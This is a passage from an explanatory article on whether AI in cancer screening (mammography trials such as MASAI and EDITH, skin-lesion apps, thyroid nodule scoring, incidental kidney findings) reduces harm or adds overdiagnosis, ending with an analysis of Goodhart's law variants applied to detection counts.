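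The number of false positives was similar with AI (772) and without it (765). Specificity, the share of women without cancer who receive a normal result, was 98.5% in both groups. These figures are reassuring about false alarms but do not measure overdiagnosis.

The types of cancer provide some indirect evidence, since cancers of a higher grade tend to be more aggressive.

| Cancers found at screening | With AI | Standard | Difference |
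|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, grade I | 100 | 67 | +33 |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 | +10 |
| Invasive, grade III | 35 | 29 | +6 |
| Invasive, no grade | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| DCIS, grade I | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DCIS, grade II | 29 | 20 | +9 |
| DCIS, grade III | 32 | 20 | +12 |
| Other in situ | 4 | 2 | +2 |

Hernström and colleagues emphasise that low-grade DCIS did not increase, but standard reading found only three such lesions, too few for the comparison to show much. The researchers accept that the nine extra cases of grade II DCIS could add to overdiagnosis. The Dutch model of breast screening suggests that some high-grade DCIS is overdiagnosed too.

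Grade I invasive cancers increased the most, accounting for 33 of the 76 extra cancers. These are the invasive cancers most likely to grow slowly, so the extra detections could still include overdiagnosis even though low-grade DCIS did not increase.

The sizes of the tumours are more encouraging. Detections of invasive tumours of 11 to 20 mm rose by 45, while detections of those 10 mm or smaller rose by only 13. If AI had mainly been finding the kind of tiny tumours that pathologists discover at autopsy, detections of the smallest tumours should have risen most. However, size alone does not show how fast a tumour was growing.

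An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women found 22 extra in situ cancers and 19 extra invasive ones, and Lång and colleagues said the in situ increase could be a concern for overdiagnosis. By the end of the trial there were 23 extra in situ cancers and 53 extra invasive ones, so nearly all of the later increase was in invasive cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had become better at working with the AI. Some early in situ diagnoses may also have changed after surgeons found invasive cancer that the biopsy had missed.

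Results from older detection software gave a reason to watch the in situ count. In a study that Lång and colleagues cite, in situ diagnoses rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms with that software, but invasive cancer showed no matching rise. The increase could have been due to chance, but the software also produced more false positives, and its benefits did not justify its use.

### Interval cancers and the reported 12% reduction

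MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screens or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. This is a better test than the number of cancers found, because most interval cancers are diagnosed after they cause symptoms, so finding harmless tumours has little effect on the rate of interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the standard group's, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18.

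MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The top of the range is 18% more, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly. The result is useful to health services short of radiologists, because nearly halving the number of readings did not cause a large increase in missed cancers.

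The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Its data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The trial was "not powered to show superiority", according to its report, which Hall (2026) quotes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

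Publicity for the trial nevertheless presented a 12% reduction in interval cancers as a finding. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces an announcement from The Lancet, reports that AI reduces breast cancer diagnoses by 12% in the years after screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the same figure, and neither article includes the uncertainty range. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, also put the figure in the headline of its announcement, *MASAI RCT* (2026). The reduction amounts to 11 fewer interval cancers among about 53,000 women, 82 instead of 93.

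### The case for a benefit

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Doctors divide invasive breast cancers into subtypes, of which luminal A usually has the best outlook. The other subtypes, grouped in the trial as non-luminal A, are more likely to appear between screens. The ranges in the table were calculated from the counts using the usual formula for comparing two rates.

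| Interval cancers | With AI | Standard | Change | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | −16% | −38% to +14% |
| Larger than 20 mm or locally advanced | 38 | 48 | −21% | −48% to +21% |
| Non-luminal A | 43 | 59 | −27% | −51% to +8% |

All three differences favour AI, but each could be due to chance. They are also not independent, because any tumour that is both large and aggressive counts in every row.

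Radiologists found 98 non-luminal A cancers at screening with AI and 77 without it, and the AI group had 16 fewer of these cancers between screens. We would expect this pattern if AI caught aggressive cancers earlier. It is the best evidence in the trial that some of the extra detections helped women, though only data on deaths or later advanced cancers could confirm it.

### Where the other extra cancers came from

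AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening, but the interval cancer rate was only 0.21 per 1,000 lower. This leaves about 1.2 extra diagnoses per 1,000 women (uncertainty range roughly 0.2 to 2.2). In the whole trial, doctors diagnosed 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, a difference of 65.

Some of these 65 extra cancers may be ones that later screening or symptoms would have revealed. Others may be overdiagnosed, and part of the difference may be due to chance.

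| Type | Found at screening: AI, standard | Interval: AI, standard | Net extra with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, non-luminal A | 98, 77 | 43, 59 | +5 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unknown subtype | 172, 140 | 32, 30 | +34 |
| In situ | 68, 45 | 7, 4 | +26 |
| All | 338, 262 | 82, 93 | +65 |

A drop in interval cancers offset most of the extra aggressive cancers found at screening. Almost all of the remaining surplus is in situ cancers and mostly luminal A invasive cancers. These types are the most likely to be overdiagnosed, but they are also the most likely to have a long lead time. A slow-growing cancer found early in 2022 might not have caused symptoms until 2028, so two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish overdiagnosis from a long lead time.

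If all 65 were overdiagnosed, they would make up 19% of the cancers found at screening with AI, in addition to any overdiagnosis that standard screening causes. If the 76 extra detections were overdiagnosed at the same rate as other screen-detected cancers, the earlier estimates of 3.7% and 15.4% would imply between 3 and 12 additional overdiagnosed women. The true share could be higher, because cancers that only AI finds may differ from those that radiologists find unaided.

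Later screening rounds could help show how much of the AI group's surplus is overdiagnosis if clinics read both groups' mammograms in the same way. Suppose two radiologists read everyone's next mammogram without AI and find 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group. If they would have found all the surplus cancers in this round anyway, the AI group's rate should be only about 3.8 per 1,000. If they would have found none of them, the rate will be 5.0 in both groups and the AI group will still have 65 more diagnoses in total. Some slow-growing cancers may take several rounds to appear, but any surplus that persists for many years is probably overdiagnosis.

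The comparison will be much less informative if clinics start using AI for everyone, because overdiagnosis in the standard group would then hide the excess, as it can in the older mammography trials. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI. Researchers could still check whether the AI group has fewer large or node-positive cancers at the next round, which would suggest that earlier detection had prevented some cancers from advancing.

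MASAI covered only one round of screening. Lång and colleagues note that a more sensitive method may find a backlog of cancers when clinics first use it, and fewer afterward. In interviews for Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (2026), the radiologists Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis also cautioned that it is unclear whether the benefits will last.

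### Why sensitivity rises when AI finds harmless cancers

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, a difference that was statistically significant. In a screening trial, researchers usually calculate it by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

sensitivity = screen-detected ÷ (screen-detected + interval)

Sensitivity in the standard group was 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76), or 74%. If AI had prevented no interval cancers and all the extra cancers it found were harmless, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. More than two-thirds of the reported improvement would therefore have occurred even if AI had helped nobody. The rest comes from the lower rate of interval cancers, which may be due to chance.

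Overdiagnosis raises sensitivity because harmless tumours count as successes when screening finds them. Those it misses cause no symptoms, so they do not become interval cancers and are never counted as failures.

This measure reveals little about how many in situ cancers screening misses, because these cancers seldom cause symptoms. Only 7 in the AI group and 4 in the standard group appeared as interval cancers. Radiologists using AI found about 50% more in situ cancers, yet measured sensitivity for them was about 91% with AI and 92% without. A method that missed most harmless DCIS would score about as well as one that found nearly all of it.

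The positive predictive value of recall, the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, also doesn't distinguish harmful cancers from harmless ones. It rose from 25.5% to 30.5% in MASAI. Since the number of false positives was almost unchanged, the rise came from the extra cancers detected.

### Larger studies without random assignment

Germany's PRAIM study, which Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, was larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites, and radiologists chose whether to use AI. With AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower.

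PRAIM shows that higher detection is possible in ordinary practice across many clinics. But the mammograms radiologists read with AI may have differed from those they read without it, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. The published comparison covers detection and recall, not interval cancers, so it can't show whether the extra cancer detected per 1,000 women was found early or overdiagnosed.

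Google tested an experimental AI system on mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Google's own account of the research, *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* (Matias and Shetty, 2026), reports that the system reviewed mammograms from 125,000 women and identified 25% of the interval cancers that the original screening had missed. Another study, using scans from over 50,000 women, estimated that AI could cut reading work by 40% if it replaced the second reader.

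The interval cancer result is relevant to benefit because most of these tumours went on to cause symptoms. But the AI did not change these women's care, so the study does not show how many of the cancers doctors would have confirmed and treated earlier. In a simulated review, specialist panels sometimes overruled the AI when it had correctly identified a cancer.

Retrospective studies of this kind also tend to hide overdiagnosis. If AI flags a harmless tumour that nobody biopsied, the researchers count it as a false positive, but in a clinic the same flag could lead to a biopsy and a cancer diagnosis. Google also ran its system live on more than 9,000 cases at 12 London sites, but did not use the results in patients' care, so that study has the same limitation.

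### MRI for women with high AI scores

ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm published at the end of November 2026, used AI to identify women who might benefit from a further test. The AI analysed mammograms from 59,810 women whose results had been normal. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the AI classed 4,555 of them, or 7.6%, as at high risk of a missed cancer. Of these, 1,315 were randomly assigned either to be offered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or to have routine screening alone.

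The main outcome was delayed detection, which included interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening?* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months, detection was delayed for 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. If the groups were of similar size, that is about 17 women compared with 3. The rate of interval cancers alone was 19.4 per 1,000 lower with MRI.

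This is stronger evidence of earlier detection than MASAI provides. The outcome counts only cancers that surfaced between screens or were more advanced, so finding a small, harmless tumour with MRI does not improve the result. The exception is a harmless tumour that would have grown past 15 mm by the next mammogram. It counts as a delayed detection in the routine group, so finding it sooner with MRI looks like a benefit.

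However, the outcome does not measure overdiagnosis, because MRI could find many small, harmless cancers without changing the reported rates. Judging that harm would require comparing the total number of cancers in the two groups over several more rounds. The trial also gave MRI only to women whom the AI had selected, so it tests the value of MRI in that group more directly than the value of using AI to select women. Gudmundsson reports that delayed detection affected just under 3 per 1,000 women with low scores, which suggests that the AI identifies women at higher risk.

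The researchers say longer follow-up is needed to learn whether earlier detection reduces deaths. The AI is still a research tool and is not approved for clinical use.

### England's EDITH trial

A much larger randomised trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. About 30 screening centres will take part, and each will use one AI system chosen at random from those in the trial.

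The trial assigns whole clinic days to one of three methods. In the first, two human experts read each mammogram, as they do now. In the second, a human expert reads it first, and AI replaces the second reader, looking for cancers the expert may have missed. In the third, AI scores the mammogram first, and the score determines whether one or two human experts read it.

The trial's main outcomes are the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled, according to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025). The researchers will consider one extra cancer per 1,000 women a worthwhile improvement, a threshold they based on MASAI. They will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. AI could therefore meet both criteria even if every extra cancer were harmless.

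The secondary outcomes are more informative. The researchers will record the size, type and grade of the cancers, count interval cancers over three years, and compare how many cancers each group has at its next screen. But they plan to do the main analysis before the interval cancer data are complete, so health officials may have to decide whether to adopt AI before they have the most important results.

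Even a trial of this size may not show whether AI reduces interval cancers. With about 220,000 women in each group and the same rates as in MASAI, there would be roughly 340 interval cancers with AI and 390 without. The uncertainty range for this 12% reduction would run from a 24% reduction to a 2% increase. Women in England are screened every three years, which should mean more interval cancers and a more precise estimate, though random assignment by clinic day may reduce the precision slightly.

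The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) lists extra recalls, anxiety and radiation as possible disadvantages, and finding more cancers as a possible benefit. It doesn't mention overdiagnosis or explain that finding more cancers could also mean more of it, though women may read about overdiagnosis in the standard screening leaflet.

### Risk scores sold directly to women

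Companies have begun to sell AI assessments of mammograms outside screening programmes. Clairity Breast, which American regulators approved in June 2025, uses a recent mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of developing breast cancer over the next five years. It classes her risk as average (below 1.7%), intermediate (1.7% to 3%) or high (above 3%). *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) reports that the health company Everlywell sells the test for $249 without a doctor's order.

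A high score can lead to more frequent scans, MRI or drugs that lower the risk of breast cancer. Yet among 1,000 women with a five-year risk of 3%, about 970 will not be diagnosed with breast cancer in that time. The family physician Kenny Lin, whom Schwitzer quotes, points out that nobody knows whether more accurate risk prediction improves women's health. Trials of two of these drugs, tamoxifen and raloxifene, found fewer diagnoses but no reduction in breast cancer deaths.

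ScreenTrustMRI provides some support for acting on AI risk scores, but it used a different system and offered every woman in one group a defined next step. A woman who buys a score online has to work out the next step with her own doctor. Debra Monticciolo, who chairs a screening group at the American College of Radiology, also worries that women with low scores will skip screening.

Welch told The New York Times that the most useful test would identify the women likely to die of breast cancer, since those are the people doctors could help. A score that predicts diagnosis can also appear more accurate than it is, because women with high scores will have more scans. Those scans will find more cancers, including harmless ones, and the diagnoses will seem to confirm the prediction.

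## AI for skin, thyroid and incidental findings

National breast screening programmes invite women of set ages at set intervals. AI for other cancers often has no such limits, because it runs in phone apps, on ultrasound machines and on scans ordered for another reason. It could increase overdiagnosis by leading more people to have tests, by using a cautious cut-off, by revealing smaller lesions or by finding tumours nobody was looking for. A randomised trial has tested the effect of giving more people a skin app. The increase from smaller lesions and incidental findings is still mostly a prediction.

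### More people tested: skin apps

SkinVision is a phone app that rates a photograph of a skin lesion as low or high risk. In 2019, a Dutch insurer offered it free to 2.2 million adults, and fewer than 1% completed an assessment. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users with those of 56,880 similar non-users. Over a year, 6.0% of users and 4.6% of non-users had a claim for a malignant or premalignant lesion. The gap was much wider for benign growths, at 5.9% and 1.7%. Family doctors did 75 biopsies and excisions per 1,000 users, compared with 34 per 1,000 non-users.

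People who download a skin app are probably more worried about their skin than people who don't. Even users who received only low-risk ratings were about twice as likely as non-users to have a claim for a benign growth.

The SPOT trial removed this difference by assigning the app at random. Researchers at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam invited about 226,000 adults insured with another company, and 19,009 joined. Three-fifths got free access to SkinVision for a year, and the rest got usual care. The trial's report, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, gives most of the SPOT figures below, and the melanoma rates come from The Hospitalist.

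| Over one year | Claims study: users, non-users | SPOT: app, no app |
|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 4.1%, 3.1% | 2.7%, 2.3% |
| Melanoma | Not recorded | 0.26%, 0.31% |
| Care for benign skin lesions | 5.9%, 1.7% | 3.9%, 2.6% |
| Average cost per person | €65, €43 | €63, €47 |

In SPOT, the differences in cost and in care for benign lesions were statistically significant, but the difference in cancer was not. The excess in benign-lesion care was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.2 in the claims study, so self-selection probably explains much of the earlier gap. SPOT also counted people who had access to the app but never used it, which would dilute any effect.

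The trial's report attributes the extra care for benign lesions to overdiagnosis, but these lesions were false positives because they turned out not to be cancer. SPOT provides good evidence that the app causes false alarms but very little evidence about overdiagnosis. The melanoma rates correspond to only about 30 cases with the app and 24 without it. By the usual formula, these figures are compatible with anything from half as many melanomas with the app to over 40% more, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial rise.

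If the small surplus of skin cancers is real, it must consist of types other than melanoma, mainly basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas. These are much less likely to kill, so finding them a year earlier matters less.

Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, told a 2026 congress in Prague that her team was "a bit flabbergasted" not to find more cancer with the app. She suspects that joining a skin cancer study prompted people in the control group to have worrying moles checked. Participants were nearly three times as likely to be diagnosed with a malignant or premalignant lesion as people who ignored the invitation. Longer follow-up may not settle the question, because the researchers gave the app to both groups in the second phase.

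The commentary *AI-based skin cancer detection* takes a more favourable view of the claims study. Each additional malignant or premalignant lesion cost €2,567 to find, similar to the cost with whole-skin examinations by American dermatologists. The commentary attributes users' higher costs partly to better access to care. However, Smak Gregoor and colleagues themselves point out that the lesions found include actinic keratoses, rough patches of sun-damaged skin that doctors have less reason to find early.

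### A cautious cut-off

Developers often set the cut-off low because missing a melanoma seems worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) tested such a cut-off in the PROVE-AI study, published as *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*. Dermatologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, photographed 603 lesions they had already decided to biopsy. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off in advance at a level meant to flag 95% of melanomas. After seeing the AI's score, the dermatologists recorded whether they would still do a biopsy, but they biopsied every lesion whatever they had answered.

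| Lesions | Melanoma in situ | Invasive melanoma | Not melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for biopsy | 49 | 46 | 508 | 603 |
| Above the AI's cut-off | 48 | 44 | 318 | 410 |
| Dermatologist would still biopsy | 49 | 42 | 337 | 428 |

The AI caught 92 of the 95 melanomas but flagged 410 lesions in total, including 63% of those that were not melanoma. The dermatologists already planned to biopsy all of these lesions, so following the AI would have avoided 193 biopsies but missed three melanomas. If people used the same cut-off on moles that nobody was worried about, every flag could lead to a biopsy that would not otherwise have happened. The AI would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary moles, but there are far more of them.

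Fewer biopsies would not have reduced overdiagnosis here. More than half of the melanomas were in situ, and only two of the invasive ones were at least 1 mm thick. With the AI's help, the dermatologists would have avoided biopsies of 171 other lesions but still biopsied every in situ melanoma, the type most often overdiagnosed. The four melanomas they would have left unbiopsied were all invasive. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a tool for reducing overdiagnosis should do the opposite.

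The AI also raised the dermatologists' average estimate of the chance of melanoma from 20% to 24%, although only 16% of the lesions were melanomas. However, they became better at ranking the lesions by risk.

A Swedish test in primary care found a similar trade-off. According to EBM Focus' *Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Identification*, acting on the AI's flags instead of only on the doctors' strong suspicions would have led to 72 more biopsies and found 8 more melanomas. The doctors already planned to biopsy or refer all of these lesions, so they would not necessarily have missed those melanomas.

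### Does AI find dangerous melanomas earlier?

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 prospective studies, which test AI on patients as they come to a clinic, and found that AI performs about as well as dermatologists. AI detected 80.9% of melanomas and dermatologists detected 78.6%. Specificity was 75.6% for AI and 75.3% for dermatologists.

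In all three studies that tested AI and dermatologists on the same patients, AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity. In one of them, AI correctly cleared 88.9% of harmless lesions and found 81.6% of malignant ones, while dermatologists cleared 72.1% and found 84.2%. AI therefore does not always flag more harmless lesions than dermatologists do. Its specificity across the studies ranged from 37.4% in PROVE-AI to 98.3%, probably in large part because cut-offs and patients differed.

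The evidence has important gaps. Nine of the 11 studies included only lesions that were pigmented or already looked suspicious. Only one study provided usable figures for dermatologists working with AI, which is how most clinics would use it.

These accuracy figures don't show whether AI finds dangerous melanomas sooner. *AI Dermatology's Unfulfilled Promise* (Zeuner and Brinker, 2026) argues that nearly every paper on AI and melanoma cites early detection as its purpose, but few test whether AI achieves it. Most public image collections don't record how thick each melanoma was. Prize-winning models did much worse on a set with many in situ and thin melanomas than on the standard sets. Titus Brinker also worked on the 2026 review, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

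The best result Zeuner and Brinker cite is for PanDerm, an AI model that examined series of photographs of 89 lesions that turned out to be melanomas. It picked up suspicious change at the first time point in 77.5% of the series, compared with 32.6% for clinicians. Using a series tests early detection more directly than using a single photograph. However, a model that flags more moles of every kind will also catch more melanomas early, and the result does not show how many of the 89 would have become dangerous. Zeuner and Brinker want future studies to measure melanoma deaths, unnecessary procedures and the burden of follow-up.

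### Scoring thyroid nodules

On thyroid ultrasound, AI is mainly used to help decide which nodules need a needle biopsy. Many doctors use a scoring system called ACR TI-RADS, which gives points for a nodule's composition, brightness, shape, margin and bright specks. The total determines the nodule's category, from TR1 to TR5. The system recommends a biopsy for TR3 nodules of at least 25 mm, TR4 nodules of at least 15 mm and TR5 nodules of at least 10 mm.

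A small disagreement about a thyroid nodule's appearance can decide whether a patient has a biopsy. A solid nodule that looks darker than the surrounding gland scores 4 points, which makes it TR4, and at 12 mm it does not need a biopsy. If the reader also judges it taller than it is wide, it gains 3 points, moves to TR5 and qualifies for one. Some AI systems assign these points, while others classify the nodule directly as benign or malignant.

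Four recent studies compared how many biopsies AI and doctors would recommend for the same nodules.

| Study | Nodules | Biopsies by doctors' judgment | Biopsies by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence*, China | 4,572 | 4,572 | 1,730 |
| Kotan and Evren (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, Turkey | 1,009 | 993 | 469 |
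| Goens, Apey and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence model for thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy indication*, Chile | 101 | 48 to 82 | 69 |
| Wehmann, Freesmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules*, Germany | 276 | 106 | 118, or 69 with an adjusted score |

The Chinese and Turkish studies, which had the most favorable results for AI, included only nodules that doctors had already biopsied. AI could hardly recommend more biopsies than the doctors had, so a reduction was almost inevitable. The Chilean study had the same restriction, but it compared the AI with a radiologist and an endocrinologist who rescored the nodules. The AI recommended as many biopsies as the radiologist using ACR TI-RADS, fewer than the endocrinologist using the same system, and more than the radiologist using a different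 one.

Only the German study included every patient with a nodule. Its AI recommended 118 biopsies, 12 more than the experts, but only 69 after the doctors switched on the manufacturer's adjustment. None of the 276 nodules was found to be cancer during two years of follow-up, though most had no biopsy. The lower figure therefore looks better, but the study can't show whether the adjustment would also dismiss real cancers. The AI and the experts often disagreed about which nodules were suspicious. Of the 27 nodules that the experts placed in the highest category, the unadjusted AI placed only seven there.

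The Turkish result is hard to reproduce because Kotan and Evren used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, without recording the version or the exact wording of their requests. ChatGPT rated all 48 cancers confirmed by surgery as high-risk, but only 73 of the 1,009 patients had surgery.

Ni and colleagues report that AI would cut unnecessary biopsies from 68.5% to 9.1% of all 4,572 nodules. Of the 1,730 biopsies the AI would still recommend, 415 (24%) would be of benign nodules. That is still a large improvement on 68.5%, if it holds when doctors act on the AI's recommendations. So far the figure is calculated from stored images, and the company that makes the system took part in the study.

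### Very small tumours

The same study is the only one of the four that reports how many very small cancers the AI would clear. The AI would have cleared 123 malignant nodules, all papillary carcinomas, including 70 microcarcinomas, which measure 1 cm or less. Ni and colleagues count all 123 as errors, but some of these errors would have spared patients an overdiagnosis, since tumours of this kind made up much of the Korean epidemic. However, 25 of the 123 had grown beyond the thyroid and 23 had reached nearby lymph nodes, so the cancers the AI cleared were not all harmless.

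The researchers recommend continued monitoring of nodules that the AI classifies as benign. Clinical Thyroidology for the Public's *The AI "goalkeeper"*, a summary for patients from the American Thyroid Association, gives the same advice. Monitoring is less invasive than surgery, but repeated scans give doctors more chances to find and biopsy a small cancer.

The review *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* describes other software that marks "tiny and easily overlooked micronodules" during a scan, and calls it particularly valuable for population screening. Small thyroid cancers are common at autopsy, so this software could lead to many more diagnoses, though no study described here has measured whether it does. Doctors who followed the size limits in ACR TI-RADS would not biopsy most of these nodules, but Korean doctors biopsied many small nodules before they had clear guidelines.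 AI does not always find smaller tumours. In the Swedish mammography trial, most of the extra invasive cancers measured 11 to 20 mm.

AI could also make mass thyroid screening easier to run. *Consensus on artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound management for thyroid nodules* (2026), a statement by Chinese specialists, reports that screening has revealed many more nodules and greatly increased the workload of ultrasound departments. If AI reduces the work per patient, hospitals could screen more people with the same staff. The specialists see this as a benefit because they consider it proven that ultrasound screening reduces thyroid cancer deaths. But in the Korean data, regions that screened more did not have clearly fewer deaths.

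### Findings on scans taken for other reasons

Doctors already find many kidney tumours on abdominal scans ordered for something else. American kidney cancer diagnoses rose for decades while deaths stayed flat. A radiologist looking for the cause of back pain may pay little attention to the kidneys, whereas software could check them on every scan at little extra cost.

Many CT scans are done without injected contrast dye, which makes small kidney tumours hard to see. A University of Cambridge group built software to find them in these scans. McGough, Buddenkotte and colleagues (2023) report in *Automated Small Kidney Cancer Detection in Non-Contrast Computed Tomography* that it found 61.9% of small kidney cancers, with a specificity of 92.7%. They suggest that it may make kidney cancer screening possible.

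At that accuracy, false positives would far outnumber cancers. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 people scanned have a small kidney cancer. The software would find about 12 of them and wrongly flag about 730 other people, or roughly 60 false alarms for each cancer it found. Better software could reduce the false alarms, but it would also find more of the 20 cancers, including any that would never cause harm.

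Nobody knows how many of those cancers would be harmless. Some of the kidney tumours that radiologists tracked before surgery grew slowly or shrank, so some of the extra diagnoses would probably be overdiagnoses. Early detection might also save some people whose cancer would otherwise spread before causing symptoms. Accuracy on stored scans doesn't measure how often either would happen, so the effect of such software on overdiagnosis is still a prediction.

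Whole-body scans of healthy people would search every organ at once, including the thyroid and the prostate, where harmless cancers are common. False alarms would also accumulate. If AI checked ten organs with 92.7% specificity for each, and its errors were independent, 53% of people without cancer would have at least one false alarm. Raising specificity to 99% would cut that to about 10% but would not reduce overdiagnosis.

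### When AI spares people biopsies

AI has a better chance of reducing harm when it sorts patients who already have a suspicious lesion. In Britain, clinics can use a system made by Skin Analytics, which assesses photographs of such lesions, to help decide who needs an urgent appointment. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device*, analysed 116,419 lesions assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. The system classed as benign 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged harmless by eye. It also classed as benign 23.7% of those that a biopsy had shown to be harmless, so the researchers conclude that it could avoid nearly one in four unnecessary biopsies. Its sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1% across types of cancer and precancer.

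This is the largest body of evidence that AI can spare people biopsies, but all the researchers work for the manufacturer. A dermatologist reviewed every lesion, so the number of avoided biopsies is an estimate of what would happen if the system worked alone. The researchers also report that 99.9% of lesions the system called benign were not melanoma, but a system that called every lesion benign would have scored about 98%, because only about 2% of lesions with a confirmed result were melanomas.

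Avoiding the biopsy of a benign mole prevents a false positive, not an overdiagnosis. But pathologists disagree about borderline moles and will call some of them melanoma, so AI could still reduce overdiagnosis indirectly if it spared people biopsies of those moles. It would reduce overdiagnosis much less if it prevented only biopsies of moles that every pathologist would call benign.

Wakkee's team plans to study SkinVision as a triage tool for people who are already worried about a lesion. In a pilot study of 50 patients who wanted to see their doctor, half said they would stay home if the app gave a low-risk rating. The team is now checking what patients actually do, because the insurance claims suggest that a low-risk rating does not always reassure them.

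## Detection as an instance of optimizing a proxy

The number of cancers found is a proxy for the longer and better lives that screening is meant to bring. Economists and computer scientists have studied what happens when people optimize a proxy too hard, and their work helps explain how Korean doctors could diagnose many more thyroid cancers without a clear effect on deaths.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

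Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in a 1975 talk on monetary targeting, the policy of steering the economy by controlling the money supply. He told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it to control the economy, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

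*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, which often occur together. Each resembles some feature of the cancer cases, though none fits perfectly.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the target plus random error, so anyone who picks the option with the highest proxy value tends to pick one with a large error. If the true value and the error vary equally, an option that scores 10 points above average on the proxy can be expected to be only 5 points above average in true value. A health service would have this problem if it compared ten detection systems and bought the one that found the most cancers, because that system would probably also have found more harmless ones than average.

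But random error only shrinks the gain. The option with the highest score is still the best choice, so this variant cannot explain why a large rise in Korean diagnoses brought so little benefit. The errors in cancer detection also aren't random. Harmless tumours can only add to the count, and their share of it grows as doctors search harder.

In the extremal variant, people learn how a proxy relates to the target under ordinary conditions, and optimization then takes them into conditions where the relation is different. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up.

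This is the best match for thyroid cancer. Doctors learned how dangerous the cancer is from patients who had lumps or other symptoms. Ultrasound then let them find much smaller tumours, and their knowledge of the larger tumours was a poor guide to these.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a decision-maker who accepts only options that score above a cut-off, which causes problems when the cut-off is very high. In cancer detection, problems arise when the cut-off for suspicion is very low, since the most suspicious lesions are usually the ones most worth finding. Their account therefore fits cancer detection only if the proxy is the programme's total count of cancers, which becomes extreme as the cut-off falls.

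In the causal variant, someone's intervention breaks the connection that made the proxy informative. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Similarly, the falling threshold for diagnosing melanoma adds diagnoses without any change in the tissue.

Length bias is a related problem, in which a hidden common cause misleads. Slow-growing tumours are more likely to be diagnosed at an early stage, and patients who have them tend to live longer, so a programme that finds more early-stage tumours does not necessarily lengthen anyone's life. The comparison with inflated school marks is imperfect because inflated marks do nothing for pupils, whereas a cancer diagnosis leads to treatment, which sometimes saves a life.

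The adversarial variant, in which another party with different goals causes the failure, fits the cancer cases least well of the four. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Korean clinics that sold thyroid scans also earned money whether or not the patient benefited, but they did not receive a reward for each cancer they found, as the breeders did for each dead cobra. They sold a service that customers wanted, and many of the doctors probably believed in it.

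### When looking harder stops paying

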